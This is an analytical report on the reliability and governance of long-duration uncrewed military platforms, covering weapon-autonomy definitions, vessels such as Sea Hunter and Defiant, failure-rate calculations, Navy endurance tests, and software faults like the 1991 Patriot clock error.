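# Reliability and Governance of Long-Duration Autonomous Military Platforms

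## What long-duration autonomous platforms are and what people still control

A long-duration autonomous platform is an uncrewed military vehicle, vessel, aircraft or fixed system that runs for days or longer without continuous human control. The best-documented examples are boats. Software on board steers, avoids other traffic and manages the engines. People ashore or on another ship set the route, read reports sent by satellite or relay, and send new orders when a link allows it. Nobody is aboard to clear a blocked fuel filter or restart a frozen computer, so a small fault can last until the boat reaches port, and a boat that is safe for an hour under supervision may not be safe for a month without it. Engineers and commanders therefore have to plan for unattended time, when nobody can inspect, repair or redirect the platform.

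### Why militaries want them

Much of the appeal of long endurance is that a platform spends a smaller share of its deployment in transit. A vessel making 12 knots needs about a week to cover 2,000 nautical miles, a little less than the distance from San Diego to Pearl Harbor. The round trip would take up all of a two-week deployment but leave about 76 days of a 90-day deployment for the mission.

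In *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, Gassler and Trinque (2026) presented the US Navy's case for uncrewed vessels to a Senate subcommittee in April. Gassler buys the Navy's robotic systems, and Trinque directs its surface warfare staff. They compared the vessels with the Scouting Force of cruisers and destroyers that the Navy created a century ago to do large-scale reconnaissance for the fleet. The uncrewed vessels would scout, screen and harass, and could take risks that a commander would not take with a crewed ship. They would carry sensors, radio relays, supplies or weapons in standard shipping containers. The Navy wants the first of them in fiscal year 2027 and expects crewed ships to keep command of them in the hardest fighting.

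Crews also take a lot of resources to protect. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that rescuing the two-person crew of an F-15E fighter lost over Iran that April took 155 aircraft. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, the Pentagon research agency's running log of its crewless ship program, lists the gains the agency hopes for from designing a ship without people aboard, including a smaller and cheaper vessel, a more efficient hull and better survival in heavy seas.

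Links fail and pilots are scarce, so it is hard to keep a pilot at a console throughout a boat's three-month deployment. CSIS notes that jamming, terrain, distance or the curvature of the Earth can cut the connection, and that most of today's drones are useless without it. Piloting also takes a lot of people. A single strike by one small first-person-view drone in Ukraine typically occupies three to six. Round-the-clock shifts over a season at sea would require many more, which strengthens the case for letting the machine run alone.

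The Pentagon is setting up a new four-star command for autonomous warfare. A November 30 memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) sets October 1, 2027 as the date for the command to reach its initial capability. Under the memo, the command is to build cheap uncrewed forces at scale and deliver "persistent combat power". Congress must authorize any new unified command and has not yet authorized this one.

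### Three lengths of time

People who ask how long a platform can operate by itself may have any of three durations in mind.

Deployment length is the time from departure to return. It determines how much fuel the platform needs and how much its machinery wears. Endurance figures in press releases are nearly always deployment lengths.

The contact interval is the time between consecutive opportunities for a human to receive the platform's reports and send it orders. It determines how old a commander's information about the platform can get and how long a mistake can continue before anyone corrects it.

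Activation-to-engagement time is the time between a person switching on a weapon function and the weapon using force. The longer it is, the more circumstances can change between the human decision and its result.

Any one of these can be long without the others being long. Seahawk, a US Navy drone ship, spent part of 2026 at sea with an aircraft carrier's escort group and inside that group's communications network, so its deployment was long but its contact interval could stay short. A homing missile flies for minutes and may get no contact after launch. A naval mine can lie armed for months. An armed vessel that patrolled for a month, made contact once a day and had standing permission to fire would have long values for all three, and that combination raises the hardest questions about control.

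### What counts as an autonomous weapon

No definition of lethal autonomous weapons commands international agreement, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes. The most widely used terms come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which the White House in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update within 90 days. The 2023 text sorts weapons by what the human operator does:

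- An autonomous weapon system can, once someone has activated it, select and engage targets with no further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that its makers intend to engage only the individual targets, or the specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

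A "specific target group" is a particular group of targets, such as one flotilla of enemy vessels, rather than a whole class of ship or model of tank. Homing missiles that lock on after launch count as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's procedures make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on.

None of these definitions contains a length of time, so a weapon that fires thirty seconds after activation falls into the same category as one that fires thirty days after. Delay can still make the categories harder to apply. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in Just Security, a US journal of law and national security, imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Under the directive,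 it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one, and 20 minutes is a short gap on a long patrol. A flotilla steaming at 15 knots can be 360 nautical miles away after a day. If a vessel that makes contact once a day is ordered to attack that flotilla, it must rely on its software to find the same ships again.

Operator supervision has a similar weakness. An operator can stop an engagement only if they learn of it and their order to stop reaches the platform before the damage is done. If the platform is out of contact for hours, the operator cannot stop an engagement during that time, however good their console is.

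Autonomy in navigation is separate from autonomy in using weapons. The directive does not apply to an unarmed ship that crosses an ocean with nobody steering, because it excludes unarmed platforms (and mines). Conversely, Just Security describes early versions of the Switchblade 600 as a flying munition that a soldier pilots for most of its flight but that homes on its chosen target by itself in the final dive.

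Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on how people use it. Anduril, a US defense company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission cycle alone. Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, which would make the drone semi-autonomous in practice. Outsiders often cannot tell which way a weapon is being used. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya with no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes.

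### The platforms

Sea Hunter and Seahawk, each about 41 meters long, are the oldest large examples. The U.S. Navy's *Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV)*, a fact sheet from August 2025, still called them prototypes and described their work as carrying sensors for crewed ships, partly to find submarines. In January 2026, Navy Captain Garrett Miller told a conference that the pair "will no longer be experimental vessels" and would move to fleet control (Breaking Defense, 2026). That has at least partly happened. Both vessels had sailed to the western Pacific in 2023, according to Breaking Defense, but in 2026 Seahawk became the first of its type to deploy operationally with a carrier strike group, that of the USS *Theodore Roosevelt*. Directive 3000.09 reserves "fielding" for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises and experiments, so by that definition Seahawk has been fielded.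 In *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*, Seck (2026) wrote in late October that key questions remained about how the Navy means to use such vessels.

Sea Hunter sailed itself more than 2,000 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor to San Diego, according to its developer, Leidos, in a release published in Seapower Magazine as *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (2026). In the same release, Leidos reports 14,000 hours of safe autonomous operation for its vessels and software. Those hours, about 580 days, are spread over several vessels and more than a decade, so they are weak evidence about any single long voyage.

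DARPA's Defiant is the most ambitious design. The ship is 180 feet long and has no bunks, galley or passageways, because DARPA never intends anyone to sail in it. The goal is up to a year at sea without human intervention, but its record so far is much shorter. In September 2025 Defiant covered 1,100 nautical miles in five days on its first ocean passage, then another 1,000 on the way to Long Beach. Engineers spent the winter there making changes to improve its reliability, and in March 2026 it was in acceptance trials for new navigation and machinery-control software. In November Arc Boats, an electric powertrain maker, said it would supply the ship's power-management system. Its release, Seapower Magazine's *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026), describes Defiant as a technology demonstrator with an endurance of up to 90 days, a quarter of DARPA's goal. The ship's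 first purpose is to show that it can keep running, but its deck has room for up to 16 vertical-launch missile cells, according to The Maritime Executive's *DARPA Christens U.S. Navy's First Fully-Unmanned Oceangoing Ship*.

*Navy Mission Shows Promise of Autonomous Boats for Pacific Ops*, from GovCIO Media & Research, describes a 2026 voyage by the T38 Devil Ray, a 38-foot catamaran from MARTAC. The boat spent eight days some 400 nautical miles off California with no escort. It met swells of seven to eight feet, kept clear of commercial traffic under the international collision rules, and loitered for 48 hours on one engine to save fuel. People supervised it remotely throughout, over links that were sometimes constrained. MARTAC called the voyage "a real-world operation", while the Navy official in charge described it as part of an assessment of the boat's autonomy. The Navy official's description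 seems more accurate, since a test range ran the voyage. MARTAC says the boat can carry precision munitions, but nothing suggests it carried any on this trip.

Lightfish, a much smaller boat that runs on solar power, made the longest voyage of the group. In 2024 it took 73 days to get from San Diego to Hawaii, averaging less than two miles an hour. A typhoon then disabled it on the way to Japan because someone had badly sealed a vent cover. SlashGear's *The US Navy's New Solar-Powered 'Lightfish' Drone Can Patrol Oceans For Days* reports that a Lightfish reached Japan on a second attempt in July 2025, after 7,500 miles and 150 days. It stopped in Hawaii and Okinawa for demonstrations, so it did not go unattended for 150 days straight.

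| Vessel | Reported voyage | Weapons | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea Hunter, Seahawk | Over 2,000 nautical miles (Sea Hunter) | None reported; sensors | Seahawk deployed with a carrier group |
| Defiant | 1,100 nautical miles in 5 days | None reported; space for 16 missile cells | Demonstrator |
| T38 Devil Ray | 8 days, 400 nautical miles offshore | None reported; can carry munitions | Under Navy assessment |
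| Lightfish | 7,500 miles in 150 days, with stops | None reported | In early Navy use |

Underwater vehicles go longer without contact because radio barely penetrates seawater, so a submerged craft must surface or raise a mast to communicate by satellite. In December 2023, Boeing delivered the first Orca, a test vehicle for a very large diesel-electric drone submarine that the US Navy wanted mainly for laying mines. In September 2025, Australia ordered a fleet of Ghost Sharks, a smaller type made by Anduril. Zephyr, an unarmed solar-powered aircraft from an Airbus subsidiary, holds the flight endurance record after staying up for 67 days in 2025. Its operators could reach it by radio during the flight, so a two-month deployment does not have to involve long gaps in contact.

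Ukraine's ground robots, like its aerial and sea drones, are in daily use, hauling supplies, evacuating the wounded, and laying and clearing mines. CSIS describes them as dependent on a continuous link to an operator. Because they are remotely controlled for most of the mission, they are only marginally part of this report's subject.

### How much people still control

CSIS extends that description to every drone, ground robot and uncrewed surface vessel in service, which goes too far for the larger vessels. The T38 and Sea Hunter steered themselves for long stretches, and people supervised them more than they piloted them. Operators can still take remote control, however. The Miami Herald reported in April 2026 that Navy operators can control a medium-sized sea drone precisely from nearby, guide it through relays from hundreds of miles away, and send it commands by satellite from thousands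 of miles away. Operational use does not imply long periods of autonomy. *The Navy is spending billions to develop a new tool* (Walsh, 2026) reports that a Navy sea drone picked up the two-person crew of a downed Apache helicopter off Oman in June 2026, but a rescue like that takes hours at most.

In July 2026, CSIS concluded that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" in weapons. A weapon with that capability would have to take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike it, all using onboard systems. Later in the same analysis, however, CSIS says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. This probably refers to the V2U, a flying munition that Russia first deployed in February 2025. According to Just Security, the V2U can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. If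 those reports are right, CSIS's conclusion was already too strong in July, at least for short one-way flights. The US definition of an autonomous weapon is looser, and Israel's Harpy drone, which has homed on enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably meets it.

For platforms that run for days or longer, the judgment still appears to hold in December 2026. None of the vessels above is publicly known to have engaged a target it chose itself. The nearest precedent is Ranger, another Leidos-built vessel, which test-fired a large SM-6 missile in 2021. The test showed that a crewless ship can carry and fire a weapon, but not that its software can choose the target. Just Security interprets current US policy as authorizing no offensive fully autonomous weapons and knows of no report to the contrary, but adds that the Pentagon has never directly said that it deploys none.

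## How mechanical failure limits unattended time

A vessel can scout or carry missiles alone for a month only if its machinery can run that long with nobody aboard to repair it. Engineers call the probability that a platform completes a mission of a given length without breaking down its mission reliability, counting only failures that would end the mission.

### The odds of finishing a 30-day mission

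The simplest calculation starts from the mean time between failures (MTBF), the average operating time between one failure and the next. It assumes a constant failure rate, so a machine still working on day 29 is no more likely to break down in the next hour than it was on day 1. If the MTBF is 1,000 hours, the chance of a failure in any given hour is about 1 in 1,000. The machine has to survive every hour of the mission, so the hourly chances of survival multiply. Over a mission of t hours they come to

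R(t) = exp(−t/MTBF)

where R(t) is the mission reliability and exp is the exponential function.

A 30-day mission lasts 720 hours. With an MTBF of 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, its reliability is exp(−0.72), or about 49%. Only 37% of runs last as long as the MTBF, because a few very long runs pull the average up. For a 90% chance of finishing the 30 days, the MTBF has to be about 6,800 hours, or more than nine months.

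| Mission length | Chance of finishing with an MTBF of 1,000 hours | MTBF needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99.9% | 9.5 hours |
| 1 day | 98% | 230 hours |
| 30 days | 49% | 6,800 hours |
| 90 days | 12% | 20,500 hours |
| 1 year | 0.02% | 83,000 hours |

These figures are for the whole ship, which depends on many systems at once. Suppose it has ten essential systems, such as propulsion, steering and cooling, and each has a 90% chance of lasting the month. The chance that all ten last is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%. For the ship to have a 90% chance of lasting the month, each system would need an MTBF of about 68,000 hours, or nearly eight years.

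### What a second engine adds

A designer can also fit a spare. If a vessel has two engines with an MTBF of 1,000 hours each and can finish its mission on either, the mission fails only if both engines fail. Each has a 51% chance of failing within 30 days, so the chance that both do is about 26%. The second engine therefore raises mission reliability from 49% to 74%.

That result depends on the two engines failing independently, but on a boat they often don't. Both may draw fuel from the same tank, so water or dirt in it can stop both. Salt water corrodes the fittings on each. Their controllers may run the same software and so share a fault. If every failure had a shared cause, the figure would stay at 49% even with the second engine.

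In most real cases, engines share some causes of failure but not all. Shared causes reduce the benefit of extra engines most when each engine is reliable. If each engine has a 90% chance of lasting the month, two independent engines would both fail in 1% of missions, and three would all fail in 0.1%. If a tenth of each engine's failures instead come from causes that stop all the engines together, those figures rise to 1.8% and 1.1%. The third engine then adds little, and no number of extra engines can bring the risk below about 1%. At that point, a cleaner fuel supply helps more than a fourth engine.

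Uncrewed ships also have a circular dependency. *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships* (Panter and Falcone, 2022) explains that computers monitor the generators and cooling pumps, but need those same generators and pumps to run. A cooling fault can therefore shut down the equipment that would have detected it. In a fleet, ships built with the same parts can fail in the same way, so a commander who sends out five identical boats should not count on five independent chances of success.

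### Early faults and wear

The constant-rate formula works best in the middle of a machine's life. New machines fail more often because of bad welds, loose connectors and assembly mistakes. Old ones fail more often because bearings wear, metal corrodes and filters clog. Engineers can allow for this with the Weibull distribution, which adds a shape parameter k to the formula:

R(t) = exp(−(t/η)^k)

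The time scale η sets how long the machine typically lasts. The failure rate is constant when k is 1, falls with age when k is below 1, and rises with age when k is above 1.

The shape of the failure distribution strongly affects a machine's chance of finishing a mission, even when the average life stays at 1,000 hours. With a constant failure rate, the machine has a 49% chance of lasting 30 days and a 24% chance of lasting 60. A machine that fails mainly from wear (k = 3) is much more likely to last 30 days (77%) but much less likely to last 60 (12%), so a 30-day run without a failure is poor evidence about a 60-day mission.

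A machine with mostly early faults (k = 0.5) has only a 30% chance of lasting the first 30 days, but one that does has a 61% chance of lasting another 30. It therefore helps to run new equipment hard near port and fix what breaks before sending it away. This does not prevent later failures from wear. Sailors on a crewed ship change oil and filters during the voyage, but on an uncrewed ship wear builds up until the ship returns.

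### Why high availability is not enough

Operators often quote availability instead, the share of time a platform is fit for use. In the long run, it equals the MTBF divided by the sum of the MTBF and the average repair time. A machine with an MTBF of 1,000 hours that a mechanic can fix in one hour is available 99.9% of the time, but it has only a 49% chance of running unattended for 30 days without failing.

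The Australian Maritime College used a REMUS 100, a small underwater vehicle, to train more than 400 navy operators. According to Drastic News' *REMUS 100 completes 935 missions with two days of downtime*, material faults kept it out of service for two days in seven years, which puts its availability above 99.9%. Much of the credit for this excellent result goes to the college's staff, who maintained the vehicle themselves with remote help from HII, the American company that supports it. They sent it out once every two or three days on average, so it was never away from them for long. Its record shows what good upkeep can achieve, but it is almost no evidence of how reliably the vehicle would run for a month without maintenance.

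### What a crew does for a ship

Much of a crew's work happens before anything has failed. Sensors can detect some of the faults that crews deal with, but they can't fix them. Panter, a former US Navy surface warfare officer, and Falcone, who was chief engineer of a littoral combat ship when they wrote, give several examples of this work. Sailors check diesel engines every day and may hear an odd noise, or notice a little water in the lubricating oil while the reading is still within limits. In warm or shallow water, marine life clogs the cooling-water intakes, and a sailor who sees the pressure change can clean them. When rough seas shake a circuit card loose, someone pushes it back in.

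Panter and Falcone conclude that an uncrewed ship with the same equipment as a crewed one will deteriorate faster, and that the gap will grow with time at sea. They argue from engineering experience rather than failure data, but the reasoning is hard to fault if the equipment is the same. They cite IBM's crewless research ship, the Mayflower, whose first attempt to cross the Atlantic ended when a metal coupling on its generator failed. It completed the 3,500-mile crossing in 2022 despite an electrical power problem, while its sensors and machine-learning software worked flawlessly. A team ashore caught both faults early through constant contact with the ship, which a military vessel under radio silence would not have.

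The US Navy has already tried to run crewed ships with fewer people by automating more of the work. *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (Moldafsky and Fish, 2022), by two analysts at Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, reports that the automated systems did not work as intended and maintenance costs rose sharply. The Navy eventually assigned more sailors to the ships, which it could not do on a ship built without living quarters.

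### How DARPA designed Defiant to last

DARPA says that with nobody aboard Defiant to maintain it, reliability became "the new hardest problem" for the No Manning Required Ship program (NOMARS), and that the program therefore required new approaches to power generation, propulsion, the arrangement of machinery and how the ship controls it.

Some of the first contracts, in 2020, funded design studies of spreading systems around the ship and leaving maintenance to depots, according to Naval Technology. Two other companies worked on software that monitors the ship's condition and adapts to changes. DARPA also kept the hull simple so that yards that normally service yachts, tugs and workboats could maintain it.

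In Naval News' *Serco, DARPA Launch NOMARS USX-1 Defiant*, Ryan Maatta, an engineering manager at Defiant's builder, Serco, described the ship's target as 90% reliability at sea for a year. If Maatta meant a 90% chance of going a year without a mission-ending failure, the whole ship needs a mean time between failures (MTBF) of about 83,000 hours, or nine and a half years. Defiant's first ocean passage, in September 2025, lasted five days. A ship with an MTBF of only 1,000 hours would complete a five-day passage 89% of the time, so the voyage was too short to show whether Defiant meets the target.

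Backup generators can make a ship's power supply more reliable, but how much they help depends on how many the ship needs at once. The Navy plans to test four 200-kilowatt Hyliion generators on Defiant. Marine Technology News' *Hyliion USX-1 Defiant USV Chosen as Launch Platform* (2026) reports that the units can sit in different parts of the ship, so that one local accident need not disable them all. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an MTBF of 1,000 hours and fails independently. If the ship needs only one to continue the mission, the chance of having enough power for 30 days is 93%. If it needs two, the chance falls to 67%. If it needs three, the chance is 29%, which is worse than with a single large generator with the same MTBF.

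The generators also have to feed a common electrical network. Its supplier, Arc Boats, says in Seapower Magazine that the network will detect faults and recover from them without human help, and that operators will be able to start the high-voltage equipment remotely, a job that used to need a technician. Remote starting could save a mission after a power failure if the radio still has power. Arc Boats is still integrating the system, and there are no results from sea yet.

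A year at sea also takes more fuel than Defiant can carry. Naval Technology gives the ship's range as 7,000 nautical miles, which Defiant would cover in 24 days at 12 knots. In 2024 DARPA tested a way to refuel it with nobody on the receiving vessel. The drone ship Mariner carried the refueling gear, and Ranger carried a copy of the receiving station planned for Defiant. The probe connected without human help on Ranger's side, and the team pumped water across. Each refueling could also let contaminated fuel reach every engine.

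### The Navy's 720-hour engine tests

Congress was concerned about mechanical reliability, so the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 required the Navy to complete a 720-hour test before it began developing large uncrewed surface vessels. According to NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024), the engine had to run for the full 720 hours without human intervention, repairs or preventive maintenance. Six teams passed, the first in December 2023.

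| Team | Equipment that passed |
|---|---|
| Bollinger, Carter Machinery | Caterpillar 3512C engine |
| Fincantieri Marinette Marine, Carter Machinery | Caterpillar 3516 engine with lubricating oil and fuel systems |
| Gibbs & Cox, Southwest Research Institute | Cummins QSK95 engine with ABB generator |
| HII, US Coast Guard | MTU 20V 4000 M93L engine |
| L3Harris | Cummins QSK60 engine and QSM11 generator set |
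| Austal USA, Precise Power Systems | MTU 8V4000M24S engine |

A pass made that engine model eligible for future uncrewed vessels. NAVSEA also said the last test indicated that propulsion systems were mature enough to power an uncrewed ship for 30 days without maintenance, which is more than the test can support. An engine with an MTBF of 1,000 hours would pass a single 720-hour run about half the time, and showing that an engine is much more reliable than that takes far more running. It would also help to know how many attempts each team made. The last test ran from June 19 to September 5, 2024, which is 78 days for a 30-day run. NAVSEA didn't explain the extra weeks in its announcement, and they could have been spent on setup or on a restart after a failure.

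Test conditions were also easier than those at sea. The last engine tested ran at a truck company's site in Tooele, Utah, where no waves rolled it or stirred up sediment in its fuel tank. Some teams also tested fuel systems or generators, but a ship needs working gearboxes, steering, seawater pumps and computers as well. The tests are good evidence that ordinary commercial diesels can run for a month untouched, but they don't show whether a ship built around one can do the same.

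In December 2025 Congress replaced the requirement with one that comes closer to testing a ship. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) reprints the new law, which applies to programs for medium and large uncrewed surface vessels. Each construction contract must require a demonstration in which the main propulsion system, including its fuel and oil systems, and the electrical generation and distribution system run for 720 continuous hours without maintenance of any kind. The equipment tested must match the vessel's in "form, fit, and function". The Navy can't accept a vessel until it certifies that the demonstration succeeded, and until then it must hold back at least 20% of the contract financing, or 10% for a small business.

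The new rule covers more of the ship and gives the builder a financial reason to get it right. But the demonstration can still take place on land, and it leaves out steering and navigation. It also lasts 30 days regardless of how long the vessel's missions will be.

The Navy itself puts less weight on endurance. In 2025 it merged its medium and large vessel programs into the Modular Attack Surface Craft. Its request for designs that July listed long running times without maintenance as a "secondary" attribute, below the ability to build a vessel in under 18 months. The main version needed a range of at least 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, which takes 100 hours. A vessel with an MTBF of 1,000 hours would complete that trip without a failure 90% of the time. In its budget papers, however, the Navy promises deployments lasting weeks, which the same vessel would be much less likely to complete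 without a failure.

The request also listed, as a lower priority, room for eight people to live aboard for up to 14 days, which would have let the Navy put technicians on a vessel for a difficult crossing. Congress has since barred construction contracts for the first batch until the Navy certifies that the vessels will have no human support systems. Leaving out these systems saves space and money but makes the machinery's reliability more important.

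### What auditors and testers have found

Reports from 2025 and 2026 cover late deliveries more than how often large uncrewed vessels break down. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) found that the Orca drone submarine was about five years late, largely because of trouble obtaining materials and building the pressure vessels that protect its equipment at depth. The Navy accepted the first prototype in September 2025, before the contractor had finished all the required work, so that sea testing could start. It expected four more by January 2027. Starting early was a sensible way to find faults sooner, but test hours on an incomplete vehicle are weaker evidence of the finished one's reliability. GAO also reported that the Navy had no visibility into Orca's software and relied on the contractor to change it.

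GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) attributes long delays partly to the Navy's habit of fixing every requirement at the start, and recommends building and improving vessels in repeated cycles. This should produce better designs sooner, but it also makes reliability harder to establish, because after each major change some of the hours already run came from a different version of the vessel. Defiant will face this problem when it gets new generators and a new electrical network.

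The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), judges whether a system is "suitable", which includes whether it is reliable enough and whether troops can keep it running. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated 3 of 13 systems (23%) suitable, compared with 48% over the previous nine years. The other ten had shortfalls that included hardware and software reliability. The sample is small and covers very different weapons, and the report has no chapter on a large uncrewed vessel, so the ratings are a general reason for caution but do not provide a failure rate for ships.

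The MQ-4C Triton is a large uncrewed surveillance aircraft that ground crews service between flights. DOT&E found that the reliability, availability and maintainability of one configuration were not likely to sustain the planned pace of operations. The Triton program office told GAO that the aircraft had flown more than 15,000 operational hours and largely met its monthly mission requirements over the past year. These accounts are compatible because a fleet can meet current monthly requirements and still fall short of a more intensive plan. Staying reliable is harder for a ship that spends three months away from mechanics than for an aircraft that returns to them after every flight.

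Public evidence is even thinner for uncrewed boats. DOT&E observed an early assessment of the Marine Corps' long-range uncrewed surface vessel, in which a prototype travelled autonomously to a patrol area, avoided another vessel and fired munitions at simulated targets. The office reported further observations on suitability in a classified report in May 2024. No MTBF for Sea Hunter, Seahawk or Defiant appears to be public either, so outsiders cannot yet apply the formula to any of them using a measured value.

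## How software and perception go wrong over a long mission

Software doesn't physically wear out, but a program that works on the first day of a mission can still fail on the thirtieth. Errors can build up as it runs, and the platform's surroundings can change until they no longer resemble the data engineers used to train and test the software. Restarting the computer often clears the accumulated errors but doesn't help with changed surroundings.

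### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that the missile wounded another 97 people and that the defenders fired no Patriot interceptors at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the Patriot battery's computer handled time.

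After a Patriot radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will appear next, using its speed and the time of the last detection. It then processes only the radar returns from the range gate, a window around that point. A missile that appears inside the gate counts as a confirmed Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer filters out the real missile.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, which the computer had to convert using registers only 24 bits long. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the conversion lost a little precision. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 95 billionths of a second per tick. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times:

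3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels several hundred meters in that time.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 7 m | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.027 | 55 m | 20% |
| 20 | 0.069 | 137 m | 50% (tracking fails) |
| 48 | 0.165 | 330 m | 120% |
| 100 | 0.343 | 687 m | 250% |

The percentages extend an Israeli measurement of a 20% shift after eight hours. The distances assume a missile moving at about 2,000 meters per second. At 3,750 miles per hour, the speed GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 meters, which is still far too much.

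The Patriot's designers had expected it to move around Europe and run for only a few hours at each site, too short a time for the error to do harm. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in place to guard fixed targets, and the one at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The Army received the Israeli data on February 11, two weeks before the attack, but officials assumed that other users did not run their systems for eight hours at a time. They never calculated how long the system could run before tracking failed, though simple proportion gives 20 hours. On February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. Corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. Until then, turning the system off and on every few hours would have reset the clock, and each restart took only 60 to 90 seconds.

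The Israelis found the fault because they recorded their systems' performance. American commanders had portable recorders but did not use them because they feared the recorders might cause a shutdown. Their choice was understandable in wartime, but it left them without data on an error that grew slightly every hour.

### Other faults that grow with running time

Engineers call this kind of decline software ageing. A common form is the memory leak, in which a program reserves memory for a job, such as tracking a passing ship, and never releases it. Suppose a boat's computer has 8,000 megabytes to spare and loses 10 an hour. It will run out after 800 hours, so the program would pass a 720-hour test and then fail on day 34 of a 90-day deployment. If the leak depends on traffic, it will also be slower on a quiet test range than in a busy strait.

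Counters can run out too. A 32-bit counter of milliseconds returns to zero after 49.7 days, and a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second reaches its limit after 248.6 days. Programmers know about both limits but may not guard against them if they expect weekly restarts. A 30-day trial would end too early to reach either limit, but a vessel that met DARPA's goal of a year at sea would reach both unless its computers restarted during the voyage.

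The constant-failure-rate formula for machinery fits these faults badly, because the chance of failure stays near zero until the program reaches a limit, then jumps. Many short tests can therefore miss a fault that a long run would expose. A Patriot would have kept tracking Scuds in every one of a hundred eight-hour runs, even though they total 800 hours. The 14,000 hours that Leidos reports for its vessels and software would be more informative about ageing if the company also gave the longest stretch between restarts. A backup computer running the same program can reach the same limit at the same time if both computers started together.

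Scheduled restarts are the usual fix, and they generally work well. But each restart interrupts the platform's work, and it can hang when nobody is there to try again. If one restart in 1,000 hangs, a boat that restarts every eight hours has a 24% chance of at least one hang in 90 days. Restarting once a day reduces that to 9%.

Navigation errors can persist after a restart. Without satellite positioning, which an enemy can jam, a vessel estimates its position from its last reliable fix and its measured motion since then. Each estimate includes the errors in the one before. A steady half-knot current that the vessel doesn't measure will carry it 12 nautical miles from its estimated position in a day and 84 in a week. A compass error of one degree adds about 1.7 nautical miles for every 100 traveled. Radar can correct the estimate near a charted coast, but the open ocean has fewer landmarks.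 If commanders confined the vessel to an area 20 nautical miles from a shipping lane, the current could carry it into the lane in less than two days while its log still showed it inside the permitted area.

An early misjudgment can affect many later decisions. Suppose low sun makes a trawler resemble a patrol boat, and the classifier puts the odds of a patrol boat at 3 to 1 for each image. Tracking software that treats ten images as independent evidence will multiply those odds and reach 3^10, or about 59,000 to 1. But the images all share the same misleading light, so the correct odds are still close to 3 to 1. The software may then choose a route, point its sensors and write its reports on the assumption that a patrol boat is nearby. A sailor with binoculars might correct the mistake in a minute, but a vessel that makes contact once a day can act on it for a whole day.

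### When conditions no longer match the training data

Distribution shift occurs when a learned model operates in conditions that differ from those it was trained and tested on. It can happen on a short trip, but it is more likely on a long one. A boat that leaves in September for 90 days will meet lower sun and rougher seas by December. Salt and marine growth will build up on its sensors, with no crew to clean them. It may also reach waters with types of vessel that were not in its training images.

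Average accuracy can hide poor performance in some conditions. Suppose a model identifies 97% of vessels correctly in calm weather and 60% in storms. If a tenth of the test images come from storms, its average score is 93%. On a winter patrol with storms half the time, its average would be about 79%, even though the model had not changed.

A different mix of traffic can also make alarms less trustworthy, even in perfect visibility. Suppose a classifier recognizes 95% of warships and mistakes 2% of other vessels for warships. Where one vessel in ten is a warship, 84% of its warship alarms will be right. If the boat moves to waters where only one in 1,000 is, fewer than 5% will be right. An operator who learned to trust the alarms in the first area would trust them far too much in the second.

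An adversary can cause a shift on purpose. Someone who watches a boat on patrol for weeks can approach it from different angles, change a ship's lights or outline, and see how the boat responds. If each daily attempt has a 1% chance of finding a trick that works, the chance of finding one within 90 days is about 60%. The same trick may then work on every boat with the same software until engineers update it.

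In *Trust or Bust*, Cools and Maathuis (2024) reviewed 45 articles on autonomous weapons from 2013 to 2023. They list brittleness among the main challenges to reliability, noting that models can struggle with tasks only slightly different from those they were designed for. They also say that AI recognizes objects less well than people do, especially in complex settings, but the literature behind that claim predates the large advances of the past three years. Their argument about brittleness is less dated, because even a much stronger model can encounter conditions that its testers left out. However, the argument is qualitative and can't be used to estimate how much accuracy a patrol vessel would lose.

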